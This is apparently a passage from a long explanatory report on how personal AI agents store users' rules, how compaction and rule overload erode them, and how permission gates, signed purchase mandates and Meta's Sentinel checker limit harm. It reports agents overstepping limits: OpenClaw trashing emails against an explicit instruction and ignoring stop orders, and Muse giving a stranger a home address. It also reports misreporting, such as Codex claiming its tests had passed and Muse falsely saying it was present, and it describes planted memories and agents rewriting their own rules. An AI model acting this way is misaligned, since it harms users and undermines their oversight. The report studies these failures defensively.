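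Microsoft lists four protections for Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services: filtering known patterns of prompt injection, separating users' instructions from outside content, letting users see and control saved memories, and monitoring for new attacks. The list doesn't include recording where each memory came from or asking for confirmation before Copilot saves a trusted source. Microsoft says it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours.

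Filters can also block harmless text. When Google scanned web pages for planted instructions, many of its detections were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. A strict filter might stop an assistant from summarising the article that would have warned Joan about the buttons.

### Reviewing what is already there

Microsoft advises users to check their assistant's memory, delete entries they don't remember creating and consider clearing everything if they have clicked on questionable links. The advice about deleting unfamiliar entries is hard to follow. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT creates nearly all its saved memories without an explicit request, so a user won't remember creating most of them. Clearing everything would remove the reviewer's entry, but also Joan's phone rule.

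A review would be much quicker if the assistant showed only the entries that name a company or website, and where each one came from. Joan could check a dozen of these in a minute. Without knowing where an entry came from, she would have to remember whether she had ever praised that particular shop.

The assistant could also check whether its memory is distorting an answer. Cahyono had models list the essential points from the question and the user's circumstances before they saw the user's preferences. When the memories described an anxious user who liked short answers, this restored more of the missing information than a one-line instruction did in four of the five models. An agent could work out a recommendation with and without its remembered sources, and tell Joan when the two differ. Nobody has tested this on planted sources, and it would take roughly twice as much computing per recommendation.

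Deleting a planted entry, like deleting any other, can leave behind notes that the agent derived from it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites earlier work that called verified forgetting an open problem. Verified forgetting is harder with planted entries because the notes derived from them can look genuine. If the reviewer's entry led Joan to buy a certain kettle, her agent may have noted that she likes the brand. That note would be based on a real purchase and would pass a check of its origin, so when Joan removes the reviewer, the agent should ask whether she still agrees with the note.

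## Instruction files that users write for agents such as OpenClaw

Joan can avoid some of the confusion over who added a rule by writing her rules in a file herself. OpenClaw, which users message through apps such as WhatsApp, takes its instructions from a folder of plain-text files called the workspace. The model keeps nothing between sessions, so these files must supply what it needs to know about the user. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes the main files.

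| File | What it holds | Who usually writes it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Rules, priorities and working instructions | The user, starting from a template | When the user adds or changes a rule |
| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and boundaries | Both | When the user or agent revises the persona |
| USER.md | Stable preferences, relationships and current projects | Both | When a preference changes |
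| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and emoji | Both, during setup | Rarely |
| Daily notes | A log of what happened | The agent | Every day |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Mostly the agent | When something seems worth keeping |

This division of labour is only a convention, because the agent has tools for editing files in the workspace.

The software loads AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and USER.md in every session, but loads MEMORY.md only in the user's main private session. If Joan kept the rule about her phone number only in MEMORY.md, her agent wouldn't have it in a group chat, where somebody might well ask for the number. USER.md has a limit of 4,000 characters, so it suits current preferences better than a history of how they changed.

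Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, uses a similar set of files, including SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality, and short memory files that the agent maintains. Claude Code more clearly separates what the user writes from what the agent writes. The user's instructions go in CLAUDE.md, and Claude keeps its own notes in what Anthropic calls "auto memory".

### A file with Joan's rules

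Joan could put her three rules in AGENTS.md, along with a fourth about approving orders:

```text
# Joan's rules

Sources: For household products, give the consumer-testing group's
own results more weight than shop reviews. Tell me if they disagree.

Phone number: Give it only to medical offices, and only for my care.
If anyone else asks, check with me first.

In an instruction file for an agent such as OpenClaw, a user can write a rule for choosing fares, such as "Buy the refundable ticket if it costs at most 15% more than the basic fare on the same flight. Otherwise buy the basic ticket."

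Approval: Show me every order before you place it.
```

When the user wrote her rules down, she closed two gaps. "Only for my care" prevents a clinic from collecting the number for advertising, and "on the same flight" specifies which basic fare to use.

Suppose Joan asks the agent to book a flight for Friday. Before the model runs, OpenClaw builds the system prompt, the text that precedes the conversation. freeCodeCamp lists four parts of this prompt: a base prompt, a short list of the agent's skills, the workspace files and any settings for that run. Joan's rules are therefore in the context window along with her request.

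The model finds a flight with a basic fare of $300 and picks the refundable ticket at $330, which is within her 15% limit. Another airline's $280 seat no longer affects the calculation.

The airline's form requires a phone number. An airline isn't a medical office, so the model should ask Joan, who will probably agree because she wants to hear about delays. The model then shows her the completed order, waits for her approval and submits the form.

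No code checks a form against an instruction file, so the model will fill in the number if it overlooks the phone rule or decides that airlines are an obvious exception. VelvetShark, a maintainer of OpenClaw, says that "prompts aren't enforcement". Similarly, according to the workspace documentation, a section of AGENTS.md on tools "does not control tool availability; it is only guidance".

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared a 278-word rules file with a gate, a program that uses no AI model and blocks forbidden requests to a mock online service. With the gate in place, coding agents tried to do something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the file and twice with it. The gate blocked every forbidden request, and it did not depend on the model following instructions. Five attempts were too few to show whether the file made the agents more careful, and because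 of a scripting error, the file was hardly ever tested without the gate.

### What happened to Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to." The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to fit the context window. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote.

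The agent began clearing out old mail. The user's screenshot shows a command to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked what it was doing and then told it to stop three times, but it carried on. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there.

Press accounts disagree about the damage. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent wiped the entire inbox, and Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a researcher who repeated this at a conference. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

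The best evidence is a message from the agent that Yue shared. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent's statement that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". So the agent removed hundreds of emails from the inbox, but it archived some rather than deleting them. The command in the screenshot also excluded recent mail and anything on the list to keep, which contradicts the claim that the agent wiped everything. A figure of just over 200 is possible, but neither the message nor the screenshot gives an exact count.

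The agent's apology, which seems to contradict Yue's explanation, doesn't show that her rule was in the context window during the deletions. When she asked if it remembered the rule, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," but her question had just restated the rule.

Compaction is still the most likely cause, though Yue wasn't certain it was the only one. In replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have missed one.

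Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, which she sent after the deletions began. OpenClaw processes the messages in a session one at a time, so her orders may have been waiting in a queue. Commenters also told her that OpenClaw treats a plain "stop" as a built-in command, but she had sent longer messages, such as "STOP OPENCLAW".

### How often compaction drops a rule

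In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They ran 100 sessions in which the agent had to suggest deletions without carrying them out. Compaction started once the conversation exceeded 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not give it permission to delete anything.

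The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of these (8%). Of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the rule, the agent deleted emails in 28 (37%). In one session, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. A backup rule such as "Don't run destructive commands unless explicitly asked", which is in OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md, might not help there, because the agent would take the summary to mean that the user had asked for the deletions.

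A rule in an instruction file should survive compaction better than one in the chat. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents the same rules through different channels and then compacted the conversation. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was an instruction in the chat and by 45 when it was a memory entry, but did not rise when it was in the system message, which compaction did not change. OpenClaw puts AGENTS.md in the system prompt, so Yue's rule would probably have survived if it had been in that file. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* warns users not to assume that the agent will remember verbal instructions.

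Chen also found that compaction mostly affected rules specific to one user or organisation, such as a spending limit. Violations of these rules rose by 50 points, compared with 6 for general safety norms, which models tend to follow without instructions. Joan's rules are all specific to her, which makes them vulnerable to compaction. For example, no model would refuse to give an airline a phone number unless she had told it to.

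Summaries may lose fewer rules in real sessions than in Wang and colleagues' tests. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 rules from coding sessions and found that summaries had dropped 48 of them. The summarising methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of the rules the researchers planted, and none kept more than 29% of rules that came from real programming tasks. In the coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved rules that did (19%), a difference that could be due to chance.

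How often an agent breaks rules may depend heavily on which model writes the summary. In Chen's tests, an agent running on GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time after its own summary and 53% of the time after one by DeepSeek. An agent could therefore stop following a user's rule because the developer switched to a cheaper model for summaries.

Developers have tried several ways to keep users' rules from being lost during compaction. OpenClaw can prompt the agent to save important information to disk just before compaction, but this works only if the agent recognises the rule as important. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the user's rules and attach them to the summary, which preserved over 90% of them. Chen's method restores the rules word for word after each compaction. It reduced violations to zero in the main tests and added only about 47 tokens.

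### Following many rules at once

Even when a rule stays in the context window, a model may not follow it if there are many others. In 2025 the IFScale test gave 20 models between 10 and 500 instructions at once, each to include a certain word in a business report. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of such tests, reports that even the best model followed only 68% of the instructions when given 500.

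Models have improved since, but they still fail to follow every rule in a long list. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules about length, wording and layout. By 80 rules, no model produced a response that followed all of them. Writing the rules as bullet points, prose or a table made no reliable difference, and moving them between the system prompt and the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

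Models can follow far fewer rules at once when the rules are harder. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on up to 12 rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-5.5 did best, but its chance of following every rule fell below half at seven rules. For 12 of the models, this happened at three rules or fewer.

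The main reason is simple arithmetic. Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, so the chance of following all of them is roughly the product of the individual chances. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, then

chance of following all k rules = 0.95^k

If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of following all of them is 86% for three rules, 36% for 20 and less than 2% for 80. In tests, having the model plan its answer first didn't help. Letting it correct itself or try five times let it follow only one or two more rules.

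These results probably make Joan's file look worse than it is. In the tests, every rule applied to the same piece of writing, whereas booking a flight involves only her phone, fare and approval rules. The newest models are also stronger than the ones Vasileva and Eliav tested. But an agent first has to work out which rules apply, which the tests didn't require. Kutomanov describes AgentIF, a benchmark that uses instructions from real agent applications. The best model in it fully followed fewer than 30% of them.

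Rules also become less effective as a conversation gets longer. In a test with 50-turn dialogues, also described by Kutomanov, compliance with a single rule fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. In one earlier test, repeating the rules near the end of the input raised compliance by 22 percentage points on average. An agent could repeat Joan's phone rule whenever it is about to fill in a form, which would be more useful than adding another paragraph to AGENTS.md.

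### Vague wording and conflicting rules

Joan can open AGENTS.md and see exactly what she asked for, which she can't do with ChatGPT's memory summary. She can also keep the workspace in a private git repository, which records every version of a file, and copy it to a new computer. The text works with other agents too. Dhuri saved the same rules under four file names so that agents from different developers would load them.

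OpenClaw keeps its configuration outside the workspace, so her permission settings are stored separately from her written instructions. If she copied only the workspace to a new machine, the agent would still have the line about showing her every order but might not have the setting that made it wait.

A rule can be easy to read but still imprecise. "Be careful with my number," for example, leaves every decision to the model. OpenClaw recommends that each standing order specify what the agent may do, what triggers it, which steps need approval and when to stop and ask. It also suggests listing what the agent should not do. Joan's phone rule meets most of these recommendations, since it names the permitted recipients and purpose and has the agent ask about everyone else.

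Two clear rules can still conflict. Dhuri's file required coding agents to do exactly what the task specified, but also to add idempotency keys (labels that let a program recognise a repeated request), which the tasks didn't mention. Three agents followed the task and left the keys out, while OpenAI's Codex CLI added them. Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete and all tests had passed, although it failed more than half of the hidden tests.

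Dhuri hadn't planned this conflict, and the hidden tests reflected one reading of the rules, so Codex's choice was arguably reasonable. Ordinary users don't have hidden tests, which makes the result more worrying for them. If SOUL.md told Joan's agent to handle small things without bothering her, the agent might count a phone number on a form as a small thing. She should add a line saying which rule takes priority, and search all the files for conflicts when she changes one. Yue's search for "be proactive" instructions shows how easily a user can be unsure whether they found them all.

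### When the agent edits its own rules

After the deletions, Yue's agent reported that it had added a rule to its memory requiring it to show the plan, get explicit approval and then execute. She had wanted this from the start, and the rule was now in a file that survives compaction. But the agent had written the rule itself, and another time it might write down something the user never meant.

Suppose Joan lets the airline have her number. While tidying up AGENTS.md, the agent could change "only to medical offices" to "only to medical offices and companies I deal with". In the next session, the model would receive that line as Joan's own instruction and give her number to the next shop, which would be as damaging as a memory planted by an attacker.

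OpenClaw's default instructions tell the agent to keep its own SOUL.md file current, and that file can include boundaries as well as tone. Users therefore don't have to write down everything the agent learns about them. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that document what they learn as they install tools and fix bugs. Keeping these notes would be tedious for a person.

One safeguard is to keep the agent from editing its instruction files. *Memory Flush Before Compaction Explanation*, by lzwjava, quotes a log in which OpenClaw prompts the agent to treat AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and MEMORY.md as read-only while it saves notes before compaction. But this is only an instruction, which the model might not follow. Users can get firmer protection by setting the operating system to deny the agent write access to AGENTS.md, provided the agent can't change that setting.

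She could then let the agent write freely in its daily notes and propose changes to her rules there. After the airline booking, it might suggest the line "Airlines may have my number for flights I have booked." If she agrees, she copies it into AGENTS.md herself, and git records what changed and when.

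## Purchase mandates and privacy terms that other machines can check

Joan's fare rule in AGENTS.md binds only her own agent, and only if the model follows it. An airline can't see the file, so it can't tell whether she authorised an order. A mandate is a signed, machine-readable record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. The seller and the payment companies can check it with ordinary code before the payment goes through.

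The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines purchase mandates that other machines can check. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. According to the alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, writes that the alliance also received Verifiable Intent, a related design from Mastercard. AP2 is still at version 0.2, so its details may change.

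EMVCo, the technical body that manages card payment specifications, has released a draft framework that would let companies register and look up what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). One reason for the industry's interest, according to the article, is that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

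### From a request to a receipt

Suppose Joan wants a seat on a particular flight. The basic fare is $300 and the refundable ticket costs $360, which is above her limit of $345. She asks her agent to watch the fares until Friday, buy the refundable ticket if it comes within her limit, and otherwise buy the basic one. She won't be there when it buys. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes this case, which takes seven steps:

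1. The agent tells Joan what it thinks she wants and drafts her limits as data fields.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app, shows her the draft. It must run without a language model, so that the text she sees is the text she signs. She confirms it, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs the limits. It also includes the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them.
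4. The refundable ticket drops to $330. The agent puts together an order, and the airline signs its offer.
5. The agent signs its acceptance of that offer and attaches Joan's signed limits.
6. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the limits and releases a payment token for the order.
7. The airline checks the order against Joan's limits, its payment processor checks the payment, and both return signed receipts.

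If the airline or the credential provider can't tell whether the order meets a limit, it can return an error, and the agent then has to ask Joan. If she is present from the start, she sees the finished order and signs that instead of a set of limits.

AP2 has two types of mandate, each with an open and a closed form.

| Mandate | Open form, with limits | Closed form, for one order |
|---|---|---|
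| Checkout Mandate, for the seller | Which sellers and items are acceptable | The seller's exact offer |
| Payment Mandate, for the credential provider, card network and payment processor | Limits on the amount, payee, card and date | The exact amount, payee and card |

The closed mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the text of the airline's offer. An attacker who stole the Payment Mandate could not use it for a different order, because the hashes wouldn't match.

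### What a signature proves

Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a price after signing, the check fails. Joan's signature therefore proves that her key was used to sign these limits, and the airline's proves that it offered this ticket at this price. The signatures don't prove that Joan read the screen or that the agent understood her.

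Joan's signature also proves less if she doesn't hold the key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer that the seller trusts vouches for Joan's credential. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after showing her the screen, so the seller relies on the company's word that she agreed. That company must prevent the agent from using the key, because an agent that could sign for Joan could approve its own orders.

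Signatures matter most in disputes, and the first version of AP2 worked through several examples. If an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the cart, the signed cart shows the blue shoes, which helps the seller. If the agent buys something outside the signed limits without the user's approval, the mismatch is evidence for the user. A user who approves requests by reflex therefore leaves signed proof of having agreed, although card networks still set their own rules on who pays.

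### The fare rule as data fields

Some of Joan's request fits AP2's fields and some doesn't.

| Part of the request | In the mandate | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at most $345 | Maximum amount, in cents (34500) | Credential provider and payment processor |
| Buy from this airline | List of allowed sellers | Airline and credential provider |
| Buy one ticket for this flight | List of acceptable item numbers, with a quantity of one | Airline |
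| Finish by Friday | Expiry time and range of payment dates | All of them |
| Make it refundable | No field of its own | Airline, if refundable tickets have their own item number |
| Stay within 15% of the basic fare | No field | Nobody |
| Prefer refundable to basic | No field | Nobody |

The price ceiling is fixed, but Joan's rule depends on a fare that can change before Friday. If the basic fare drops to $280, her rule allows only $322, but the mandate would allow a refundable ticket at $340. If the basic fare rises to $320, her rule allows $368, but the mandate would block a refundable ticket at $350. The agent could ask her to sign a new mandate whenever the fare changed, but she left it to watch the fares so that she wouldn't have to keep up with them.

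Her preference for refundable tickets causes a different problem. Since she would accept a basic ticket as a last resort, the mandate has to list both as acceptable. The agent could then break her rule by buying the basic ticket for $300 when the refundable one costs $330, and the purchase would still pass every check.

The first version of AP2, version 0.1, did have a field for refundability. A sample mandate sets it to "true" and also includes an expiry time and the plain-language description "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". Code can check refundability and the expiry time, but somebody has to interpret "cool". Version 0.2 defines no field for refundability or a description, so the model has to work from what Joan said in the conversation.

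Developers can add the missing fields. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets anyone define a new limit by giving it a name, a data format and a procedure for checking it. The 15% rule would be easy to define this way, but the check would rely on the airline to report the basic fare honestly. A seller's software must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed. This is safe, but it means Joan's agent couldn't use the new field without her involvement until airlines supported it.

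A mandate can also reveal too much. In one example from version 0.1, a shopper wants a sold-out jacket in green and will pay up to 20% more. The agent puts this in a signed mandate, and the merchant's agent replies with a higher-priced offer. ArthurChiao reproduces the instructions for a sample agent that avoids this by never putting "user guidance on price" in the mandate.

Version 0.2 of AP2 puts the price ceiling in the Payment Mandate, which needn't go to the seller. But AP2 allows a seller to act as its own payment processor, and an airline that did so would learn that Joan had been willing to pay $345. By then it would have fixed the price of this ticket, but it could use the information to price her next one. Other limits are easier to hide. If Joan allowed five airlines, the agent would reveal only the entry for the airline it was buying from.

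### A limit on losses

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it treats every language model as a potential attacker. If an agent is hijacked or confused and chooses badly, checking the limits is meant to keep the worst case "strictly bounded".

For a single ticket, the limit is $345. An airline that follows the rules can't add travel insurance either, because the items in the order must match the mandate's list exactly. A mandate that allows twelve monthly payments of up to $345 puts $4,140 at risk, unless Joan also sets a lower total budget. To prevent an agent from using one mandate for two orders at once, AP2 forbids it to submit a second order until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. AP2 recommends enforcing this rule with ordinary code, not with the model.

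These checks don't show the agent which acceptable product Joan would like best. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A computer can check the price, but what counts as "close to the main stage" depends on the hall and the user. As version 0.1 describes it, a merchant with three suitable kinds of seat could ask the user to pick one or sell them the cheapest. The merchant would then be interpreting the user's taste, though it has its own interest in which seats it sells.

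Joan could tighten the mandate until only one product fits, but then she has chosen the product herself. The more she leaves to the agent, the more the result depends on how the model chooses among products that pass the checks.

### What agents choose within the limits

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied those choices in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight real Amazon listings from one category, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to buy whatever would suit a typical person. The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. This randomization let them separate the effect of a badge from the quality of the product carrying it.

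When the instructions named a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models almost always picked the one product that fitted. They were less reliable when they had to identify the better product without such instructions. When products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick that one 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. GPT-4.1 also failed to pick the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the saving was small.

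The table shows what happens to a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for the top row and the price cut are calculated from the study's published coefficients, with the other products unchanged.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
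| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Cut the price by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

All three models were more likely to choose cheaper and better-rated products. But moving a product to the top row helped it more than a 10% price cut did, even though position did not indicate quality. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the last two.

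The same coefficients show what this could cost Joan. Suppose a shop lists two identical kettles in the same column, one in the top row for $60 and one in the bottom row for $30. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, and the price subtracts 1.623 times its natural logarithm. The difference in score is

1.224 − 1.623 × ln(60/30) = 1.224 − 1.125 = 0.10

Under the sigmoid function from the earlier choice model, Claude has a 52% chance of picking the $60 kettle over the $30 one, and Gemini has a 24% chance. These figures assume the formula holds for such a large price gap, which is wider than a shop would normally have between identical products. If Joan's mandate allowed any kettle up to $60, either purchase would pass every check.

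Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to prioritise price as well made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some of the position effect remained. Khan and colleagues' test with Amazon sellers gave a similar result. So Joan's stated criteria help, and an agent that has learned them by asking her can apply more detailed criteria than a single word like "price".

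The position effect also persisted when the models received a plain list of products as data, without a web page. Many shopping agents will see a shop's catalogue in this form. A program could shuffle the list before the model reads it, so that no seller gains from being first. The program could also apply the user's weights itself, as OPEN does, which would remove the effect of position from the final choice.

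Sellers can exploit the models' habits too. The researchers had another AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the average gain in market share was 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover.

The study left out product pages, and its agents knew nothing about the person they were buying for. Its models are several generations old, and newer models made fewer mistakes on the simple tests. But an upgrade doesn't always reduce a bias. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Joan's agent could start buying different products after such an update even if her mandate and the shop stayed the same.

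### Privacy terms that a browser could read

Joan's phone rule lets medical offices use her number only for her care, a limit much like the price ceiling. In 2002, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, recommended a machine-readable format for such limits, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). A website would publish its privacy policy in this format, listing what data it collected, for what purpose, who received it and how long the site kept it. The user's browser would compare the policy with the user's preferences and then warn the user or block the site's cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors.

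Internet Explorer 6, the most important browser to use P3P, relied on a short version of a site's privacy policy made of three- and four-letter codes. By default, it blocked many cookies from outside companies, such as advertisers, if they came without acceptable codes. This encouraged companies to send acceptable codes, but they had little reason to make them accurate because the browser could not check what companies did with the data.

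*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) examined the P3P codes from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid codes, which were shared online as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies. Under the browser's default settings, 98% of the invalid policies left the cookies unblocked. Google and Facebook sent text stating that it was not a P3P policy, and Internet Explorer accepted their cookies because it ignored codes it didn't recognise. AP2's rule that an unknown limit counts as failed would have closed that loophole, but not the larger one, which was that sites could send valid codes that were false.

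P3P also had settings for types of data, purposes and recipients that few people wanted to work through, so most kept their browser's defaults. Microsoft eventually dropped support for P3P, and the consortium retired it in 2018.

### Would an agent make the difference?

A personal agent could remove the burden on users. Joan would say "only for my care", and the agent would turn that into the right codes, just as it turns her fare rule into a price ceiling. It could also read a clinic's ordinary privacy policy, so the clinic wouldn't have to publish a second one for machines. The agent might misread either her instruction or the policy, but Joan could check how it had restated her instruction and correct any mistake before it sent anything.

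The agent wouldn't remove the main cause of P3P's failure, which was that websites faced almost no consequences for posting a false policy. IEEE 7012, a standard for machine-readable personal privacy terms, is meant to change that. IEEE, an engineers' association, published it in early 2026, and its supporters call it MyTerms. The user's software proposes terms from a short list of standard agreements, instead of reading the site's policy, and the site's software accepts or declines them. Both sides keep a record, so if a clinic accepted Joan's terms and then sold her number, she would have evidence of a broken agreement, which P3P's codes never gave her.

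The standard is voluntary, so a company can decline the terms or ignore the request. Sellers have more reason to check an AP2 mandate, because they want the agent's money. Joan's agent has similar leverage over data it holds, since it can refuse to send her phone number until the clinic accepts her terms. It has much less leverage over data a site collects itself, such as which pages she opens, unless it is willing to leave the site. If the only dermatologist nearby declines her terms, Joan will probably go to the appointment anyway.

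Signed privacy terms also can't be enforced before payment, as a price ceiling can. The credential provider compares $330 with $345 before it releases the payment, and refuses if the amount is too high. "Only for my care" covers what the clinic does with Joan's number months later, inside its own systems, where her agent and other outside programs can't check. The signature would help her in a complaint or lawsuit, but she would first have to find out that the clinic had passed her number on.

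## Meta's Muse agent and the Marketplace sale that gave away a home address

Joan's agent can't control what a clinic does with her number after sending it, so the best time to catch a mistake is just before the message is sent. Meta's personal agent, Muse, is checked at that point by a separate program called Sentinel, which inspects whatever Muse tries to do online and can hold it back. But within three weeks of its launch on 8 September 2026, Muse gave a stranger a user's home address and arranged a visit without the user's knowledge.

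### How Muse gets permission

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, each user's Muse runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, where nobody else's agent can reach it. The user chooses which apps to connect and what Muse may do in each one. For example, a user can let Muse read email but not send it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* adds that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

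Sentinel runs on the same computer as Muse, but the system keeps the two apart. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) and Axios describe a process with three steps:

1. Muse proposes an action, such as sending a message.
2. Sentinel looks for an existing policy that covers the action, such as a permission the user has already given.
3. Sentinel allows or blocks the action if it finds such a policy, and asks the user if it doesn't.

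Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told users that every contact with the outside world "runs through a Sentinel which the agent can't override". This is much firmer protection than a line in an instruction file. If a control like this had limited Summer Yue's agent to reading her email, the agent could not have deleted anything, whatever compaction did to her instruction.

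Meta also keeps passwords and card details in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. When Muse pays for something, a service called Link creates a card number that works only once, so a shop that leaks it does little harm. A home address is harder to protect because a buyer collecting an item needs the real one and can keep it.

Users still have to trust Meta. According to SiliconANGLE, David Singleton, another vice president at the lab, told *Wired* that Meta's policies forbid it to look inside a user's machine, though it technically could. Later in 2026, Meta plans to release a version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. This would prevent Meta from reading the user's data, but Muse could still disclose that data in messages to other people.

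### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, wanted to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand goods. In late September he let Muse deal with the buyers as an experiment, according to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026).

*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press report, gives the fullest account of what Robb had set up. The template he gave Muse for answering prospective buyers included his pickup address. When he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, he also chose "always allow", which lets an agent repeat a kind of action without asking again.

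Muse accepted a buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup and sent Robb's home address when the buyer asked for it. The buyer turned up late at night, less than a day after Muse had started, and Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb wasn't there, and he hadn't known about the offer, the visit or that Muse had shared his address. The sale fell through, though Robb and the buyer later made amends (Arntz, 2026, *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*).

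While selling another item for Robb, Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press but did not explain it. Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he says he might use it again.

Meta told Robb that the agent shared his address because he had allowed it to. If Sentinel worked as Meta describes, it checked the message, found his "always allow" permission and let the message through. No rule required the model to wait before sharing the address, so it could do so without overlooking or evading any restriction.

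Meta's reading of the permission has some basis, since a seller puts a pickup address in a reply template so that buyers will know where to go. But sellers usually give out their address only after agreeing on a price and a time. In terms of contextual integrity, Robb's template specified the data and the recipients but left out the condition that he had accepted the visit.

Robb had assumed that Muse would check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer, whatever he had clicked. This was reasonable, because Meta promises in its launch post that Muse checks with people "before sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase", and inviting a stranger to someone's home is more sensitive than most emails.

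According to the same post, Muse provides a complete record of everything it has done and plans to do. Robb might have seen the pickup there in advance, but only if he had thought to check. A notification when Muse accepted the offer would have been more useful to him, since he had handed over the sale so that he could stop watching it.

### Which mistakes could a checker catch?

Sentinel judges actions, so it can catch a mistake only if the action itself shows signs of it. Some of Muse's four mistakes are much easier to detect this way than others.

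| What Muse did | What had gone wrong | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the address | The permission was broader than Robb understood. | A rule to hold messages that contain the address |
| Accepted the offer and arranged a visit | Robb expected a check-in that he had never set. | A rule to ask before any sale or meeting |
| Suggested a price $100 too low | Muse broke a decision criterion that Robb had set. | His minimum, and a price that code can read |
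| Said he was there | Muse made a false statement. | Robb's actual whereabouts |

The address is the easiest to catch, because ordinary code can search each outgoing message for a street name and number. But someone has to write that rule first, and the search would miss a map link or "the blue door opposite the station". A checker can't detect that a user has misunderstood a permission, because the message looks the same whether or not the user understood it.

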